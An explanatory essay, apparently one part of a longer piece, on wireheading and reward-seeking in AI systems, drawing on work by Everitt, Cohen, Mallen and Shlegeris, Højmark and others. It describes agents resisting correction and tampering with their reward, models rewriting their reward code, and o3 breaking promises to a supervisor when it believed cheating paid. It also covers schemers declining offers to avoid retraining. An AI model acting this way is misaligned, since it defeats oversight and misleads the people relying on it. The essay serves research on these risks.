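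A standard agent sets the switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn rewards, and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function behaves differently depending on whether it considers how a new one would change its later behavior. If it does, it avoids both the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always have the same reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

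The agent that collects rocks reasons like the woman who refused a drug because it would change what she wanted. This foresight protects a person from heroin, but it can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

Another proposed kind of agent doesn't treat any present reward function as final, but tries to find out what the user really wants. It would go straight to the user because it expects to learn something. However, it might ignore a correction it wrongly considers uninformative, or get its information in unpleasant ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

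All these results depend on assumptions, for example that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

A simpler solution is to build systems in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them, which Africa and Ting say is necessary to prevent wireheading. Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most barriers of this kind, so they would rather build one that doesn't want to. Designers can combine the two approaches, and those who aren't sure what an agent wants have good reason to restrict its access to its reward function as well.

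### Would an advanced agent discover the photo?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would probably find a way to tamper with its reward, and that this could be disastrous. They explain the argument in The Conversation with a magic box that rates how good the world is from 0 to 1 and displays the number. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

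The agent's past rewards fit two theories equally well. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it drops the first theory and starts trying to control what the camera sees.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through most of the assumptions. Together with the article, they come to six:

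1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so runs a test if the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the theory that its reward depends on the camera.
4. It can test the theory cheaply.
5. It has some possible way to gain lasting control of its reward.
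6. It would win a contest with people who tried to stop it.

Not every agent meets them. Cohen thinks a chess program would probably fail the third, because "I get a reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer simulating a chess game. He has also designed an agent that fails the second, though he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that meet it.

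The second assumption matters most for agents that plan far ahead. Testing the photo means giving up a day's reward of 0.8, but if the photo works, it will give the tomato robot 0.2 more reward per day than watering. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the photo would work, the test is worthwhile only if the robot has more than eight days left to use the answer, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. If it thinks the chance is 1%, it needs more than 400 days. This helps explain why one of the remedies Cohen discusses is to make agents short-sighted.

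An interviewer suggested that trainers could teach the agent that covering the camera doesn't count, by covering it themselves and pressing a button to tell the agent to ignore the reward. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the theory that its reward is whatever the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. This theory is a little more complicated, but it would fit everything the agent had observed. Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such complications could make an agent dismiss the theory.

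The agent would be dangerous after tampering because it would still try to protect its reward from threats, such as people turning it off or a comet hitting the camera. More energy and better defenses could always make the reward slightly safer, so Cohen and his colleagues expect the agent to compete with people for resources and win.

### Which of these assumptions do people meet?

People meet the first assumption by definition, and in a sense they have already run the experiment. They have known since Olds and Milner's work that an electrode can replace the things that normally bring reward, yet most still don't want one.

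Humans clearly fail the sixth condition, since no one person could overpower everyone else. This explains why people with addictions don't take over the world to protect their supply, but not why most people never try heroin.

The fourth assumption is more helpful. An agent can hold up a piece of paper, note the result and take the paper away with little risk, but someone who tests heroin risks dying or wanting more of it. People may also fail the third assumption to some extent. If children learn to care about toys and friends before they have any idea of reward, they could start with a strong bias toward the theory that those things are what matter. As for the fifth, drugs give people some control over their reward, but hardly the lasting control that Nozick's machine offers.

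None of this quite explains why people would refuse a safe and permanent machine. To explain that, we have to question something outside the six assumptions, Cohen's definition of a reinforcement learning agent as one that chooses its actions to maximize reward. If people learn from reward without choosing their actions to get it, as Byrnes believes, they could meet all six assumptions and still refuse.

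### Would a limit on reward help?

Many human desires have a limit. A hungry person, for example, usually stops wanting food after a meal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies wireheading in agents with similarly limited rewards, which researchers call bounded and homeostatic because they depend on keeping something, such as energy, near a healthy level.

A limit on reward doesn't by itself prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau's agent can never get a reward above 1, and it still uses the box. The tomato robot has the same limit, and it hangs up the photo because the photo earns 1 and watering earns only 0.8. Even if watering also earned 1, the robot might choose the photo if it made the reward more certain. Cohen's agent would keep building defenses just to raise its chance of full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%.

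### Wrong models and unintended designs

An agent that values the world acts on its model of the world, which may be wrong. Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting yourself while trying to dry your hair. The tomato robot could likewise spend ten days watering plastic plants. It would not be trying to deceive itself, but the real tomatoes would be no better off than if it had hung up the photo.

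Even an accurate model can lead to the wrong rewards if the reward function misreads it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1). After an update, the model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the numbers in the old order would encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed.

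A more puzzling case is an agent that has spent its whole life in a simulation, like the people in De Brigard's scenario. Suppose its designer told it to care about dogs, and it matched this description to the simulated dogs it knew. When it discovers that it lives in a simulation, it could keep caring about those dogs or start caring about dogs outside the simulation. The world rule doesn't determine which, because it only requires the agent to value certain things in its model, and the agent has just learned that its model was wrong about what those things are.

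Finally, a designer may not get the agent they intended. Everitt and colleagues analyze the objective a designer sets, but not whether the trained system will adopt it. Turner and Gao disagree about what training tends to produce. As long as nothing blocks the tomato robot's camera, its designer can't tell from its rewards whether it cares about the plants or the signal, and might not find out until the robot has a chance to use the photo.

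## What does the human case predict for AI systems trained by reward?

Most people know that heroin feels very good and still never take it. If most of what people want comes from reward, as Byrnes believes, an AI system trained by reward might also come to care about its work and not try to tamper with its reward. But language models learn quite differently from people, so the comparison may not hold.

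### Avoiding the first dose

Suppose a company trains a language model to write software and gives it reward when its code passes tests. Some tests contain mistakes, so the model can sometimes get more reward by cheating than by writing good code. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles taking heroin because both bring reward without the thing the reward was meant to encourage.

In both people and AI systems, reward can strengthen only behavior the learner has tried. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. They also describe an AI that is caught and penalized for a cheat early in training and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. Similarly, some people give up tequila after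 one terrible night.

But people have far more control over what they try than AI systems do. A person can decide never to go near heroin. A model's tasks are picked by the company training it, which has it attempt them so often that even rare cheats will turn up. Byrnes has had little exposure to nicotine, but he expects trainers to reward AI systems for the wrong thing many times. He also thinks it is harder to avoid trying a thought than a cigarette. An AI that is rewarded for saying what it believes will sooner or later say something it only 95% believes, get the same reward, and then start saying things it only 90% believes.

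Heroin users can lose their jobs and friends, and other people can learn to avoid the drug by seeing this happen. A model that cheats successfully gets more reward, and the problem falls on whoever uses its code, so learning from what happens to other cheating models can't protect it much.

Before a language model gets any reward, it learns to imitate people by predicting what they write, so it may say it would refuse the experience machine simply because people write that they would. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of what reward has taught it. Byrnes thinks people copy each other because they want to, whereas a model that has only learned to predict text produces whatever it expects to come next. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, this early training teaches a model to simulate characters, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic is unsure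 whether the later training also gives the model goals that don't belong to any character.

Finally, a person grows up once, but a company can train a model, test it, discard it and train another. This process is a bit like evolution, only much faster. It could weed out all models that cheat, or only those that cheat in situations the company checks.

### Models that grade their own work

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks they could game, starting with flattering the user. In well under 1% of trials, the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, though nobody had trained them to.

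Africa and Ting made tampering much easier. They had two small models answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In the second, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In the third, the models gave no grades, and the same outside measure determined the reward. The tasks were simple arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds.

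A model gets more reward by giving itself a grade of 1 than by doing the task, just as the tomato robot does with the photo. The gain is immediate, so even a model that optimizes only for immediate reward would benefit. When one of the models set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. They measured accuracy by comparing a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model that gives such a summary a high grade may not be overconfident, though Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as overconfidence. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more informative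 because both groups got the same instructions.

Grade inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. One model kept getting about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model that cheats doesn't always stop doing the task.

These models are more like the woman after many doses of the drug than the woman deciding whether to try it. They graded themselves hundreds of times, and training reinforced the high grades. A model with no concept of reward could also have learned to give itself high grades this way.

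### Cheating on a test and wanting the reward

Most of the evidence about trained models concerns cheating, also called reward hacking. The evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what will be rewarded. It separates the two because a model can learn to skip difficult tests without using any beliefs about reward, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as good behavior is rewarded.

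In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding models for cheating can make them behave badly in unrelated situations. Changing the instructions to permit the cheating can partly prevent this. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on whether it broke a rule to get it.

Researchers could test whether a model seeks reward by asking it, or by telling it what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and seeing what it does. In one test of the second kind, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Other models recognized this kind of setup as a test, and one sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

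Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by changing what models believed before the test began. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

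The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in the same training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This test is much like spoiling a rat's food to see whether it keeps pressing the lever. If the late version had broken promises out of habit, its beliefs about the grader shouldn't have mattered so much. But it kept its promise when it thought the grader wanted honesty, even though it had read that OpenAI's leaders cared more about finishing.

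The result also weakens the hope that models will be like the woman who knew about a drug's reward but didn't act on it. Learning from invented documents what graders reward was enough to change the model's behavior, even though the documents never showed an AI acting on that knowledge and the model got no reward for keeping its promise while reading them.

Højmark and colleagues also tested matters of style, such as whether a model puts text in single or double quotation marks. During its training, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more sensitive to authority in general.

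Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be connected. Redwood Research had trained two other models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, this training raised the grader's average influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 points in the other.

The method isn't perfect. On a model the researchers had trained to please users, it indicated a slight preference for the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also don't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

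No one offered o3 reward without the grader's approval, so it might have no interest in the reward signal itself, just as a student who cheats might only want good grades.

### Offering a model something like a drug

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, is the closest anyone has come to offering a model a drug. The researchers repeatedly had models choose between two options and used the choices to design inputs, called euphorics, that the models would prefer as strongly as possible. Some are images that look like static to people. One text describes warm sunlight, the smell of fresh bread and holding a loved one's hand.

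In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The researchers had designed the text to win such comparisons, so it was a bit like Tinbergen's giant egg. Euphoric inputs also made models report greater well-being and write more cheerful answers, which is better evidence because the researchers hadn't designed the inputs to have these effects.

*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) describes another experiment in which models chose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. They came to pick that option most of the time. Models that had already received euphorics were also more willing to do things they would normally refuse if someone promised them more euphorics.

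This looks a lot like addiction, but a euphoric isn't the reward signal that trains a model. Its effect on the model's behavior lasts while it is part of the conversation, whereas heroin can change what a person wants for years. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is unclear whether such models express feelings or play a character who has them. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an attempt to measure welfare by comparing what models say with what they choose, and also reports uncertainty about whether the attempt succeeded.

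Other experiments suggest that models don't work harder for things they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models rank possible outcomes, then promised them outcomes they had ranked high or low in return for work such as writing an essay. Promising outcomes they had ranked higher didn't reliably lead to better work, even when the models could reason before answering, but urging them to make an effort did help.

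Researchers judge how much a rat wants something by how hard it works to get it. By that measure, these models barely wanted their favorite prizes. Euphorics may be more tempting than ordinary prizes, or a promised reward may have more effect on whether a model agrees to do something than on how well it does it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that a model's preferences about conversations are a poor predictor of how it will behave on tasks, including whether it will cheat.

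### Which motives does training favor?

Researchers can't yet read a model's motives directly, so they also try to predict them from how training works. Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI's decisions as the result of many patterns, each of which gains influence if it leads to behavior that training rewards. A pattern might be as simple as grabbing trash when it comes into view. It might also be a motive, which makes the AI more likely to do whatever it believes will bring about a certain result.

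Suppose a model has to pass ten tests, and one of them is wrong. A model that only wants to write the program its developers intended passes nine. Several other motives would get it through all ten, and training rewards them equally. They lead to different behavior if the developers later make a believable offer of high reward for doing something useless:

| What the AI aims at | Tests passed | Response to the offer |
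|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended | 9 | Declines |
| Reward | 10 | Accepts |
| Keeping its influence after release | 10 | Declines, because accepting could lead the developers to retrain it |
| A distant goal, such as making paperclips | 10 | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| A patchwork of smaller aims and habits | 10 | Depends on the patchwork |

An AI that turns down free reward doesn't necessarily care about its work. Like the dog lover who avoids the wire, it may be protecting its chance to pursue something else later. Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI a schemer if it seeks influence to reach such a goal.

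They don't expect training to produce whichever motive gets the most reward, because training isn't strong enough to remove all the others. Imitating people may leave a model with motives that get slightly less reward. A patchwork of motives lets a model act faster, since it can follow a habit without working out what will get it reward. But patchworks do worse in unfamiliar situations, where a general motive such as seeking reward still applies.

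Human motives look most like a patchwork. People who refuse drugs also eat ice cream and work late for a compliment, and they don't seem to be pursuing any single goal. If AI systems turn out the same way, one might cheat on coding tests but be trustworthy in conversation. Anthropic researchers have trained a model that behaves roughly like that.

In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "wireheader", an AI that cares about internal activity that training has linked to success, a little like happiness in people. They say this AI would enter the experience machine. An AI that wants actual reward might refuse, because the machine would give it only the impression of reward. In that sense it would value reality, but this would not reassure its developers.

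A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection changes an AI's motives. That is a big omission here because Byrnes and his critic also disagreed about what people would choose after enough reflection.

### Is the refusal an end or a means?

Some AI systems learn goals by watching people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

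An assistant that sees Alice refuse heroin or the experience machine has the same problem. If it decides that she avoids opioids for the sake of avoiding them, it might withhold morphine when she is dying in pain. If it decides that she values reality only as a means, it might put her in the machine as soon as it could guarantee her safety.

The paper describes a small mix-up with this formula:

learned reward = (1 − *β*) × *r* + *β* × *V*

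Here *r* is how much Alice wants a situation for its own sake, and *V* also takes into account what the situation leads to. The number *β* is how far the assistant has confused the two, with 0 meaning not at all.

In the paper's example, the assistant can be waiting, at a means, or at an end. Waiting is worth 0 to Alice, a means is worth −1, and an end is worth a lot, say 20. The assistant waits about 100 steps before it reaches the means. From there it can move on to the end, after which the wait starts again. A full round takes about 102 steps and brings Alice 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the assistant instead stayed at the means forever, Alice would get −1 per step, the worst possible result.

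Because the end comes right after it, the means has a *V* about 18.6 higher than waiting. If *β* is 0.1, the learned reward for the means is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96

The assistant now gets 0.96 per step if it stays at the means, but only about 0.21 per step if it keeps going around. So it stays, and Alice never gets what she wanted. With these numbers, any *β* above about 6% leads to the same result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very small *β* can cause this if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

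A common way of learning from choices makes this mistake. People compare two short clips of behavior, and the method treats their choice as a judgment of only what happens in the clips, though they may also be thinking about what will happen next. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program that had learned its reward from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

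The proof covers only the three-situation example. The danger is greatest when a means is always available and the end is rarely achieved. Contact with reality could be such a means. Suppose Alice wants to hear unpleasant truths only because they occasionally help her fix something. An assistant that assigns a little reward to unpleasant truths for their own sake might spend all day telling her about her faults, because she always has some and fixing one takes months.

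Alice may also value reality both as a means and for its own sake, as Mill's miser might value money. The assistant then has to find out how much she values reality in each way, and it can't infer this from her refusal alone.

### Cookies and clouds

Byrnes has argued both sides of whether an AI trained by reward would pursue the reward itself. In the pessimistic argument, he imagines a machine that gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You would come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and if you could open the machine without getting into trouble, you would just take them. Similarly, an AI that understands its training might want its reward and care about its tasks only as a way to get it.

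The story is persuasive partly because people want cookies before they see the machine. Someone who breaks the machine open still wants real cookies, not the signal that cookies produce in her brain. She has skipped a pointless step, which is more like reward hacking than wireheading. The argument still needs a reason to think that an AI would want the reward signal itself.

In Byrnes's optimistic version of the story, someone secretly puts a device in your brain and presses a button to give you reward whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You come to like looking at wispy clouds, and when you find out about the device, you don't immediately stop liking them or feel an overwhelming desire to grab the button. His pessimist responds with the example of a smoker who hears of an e-cigarette that is cheaper, healthier and just as satisfying as his usual brand. If the smoker believes this, he will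 switch.

The stories differ in whether the learner knows where the reward comes from while it is learning. Blocking may protect a child who liked candy long before she heard about brain signals. Language models probably have less of this protection because they have usually been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before they receive any reward. The idea of reward is therefore available from the start and can share the credit.

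Byrnes concludes that a future AI that learns the way a brain does would scheme if its rewards depended only on outside events, though he says he has thought less about language models. But a weak desire for reward, like the one he sees in most people, needn't be dangerous in an AI if other motives are stronger, just as people who like comfort don't usually hurt others to get slightly more of it.

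On the optimistic reading, an AI could know about its reward and want it a little, but still focus mostly on its work, as people do. The late version of o3 fits the pessimistic reading better, since it kept or broke its promise mainly based on what it thought would earn reward. But it had no safety training, so it may not be representative of AI systems in general.
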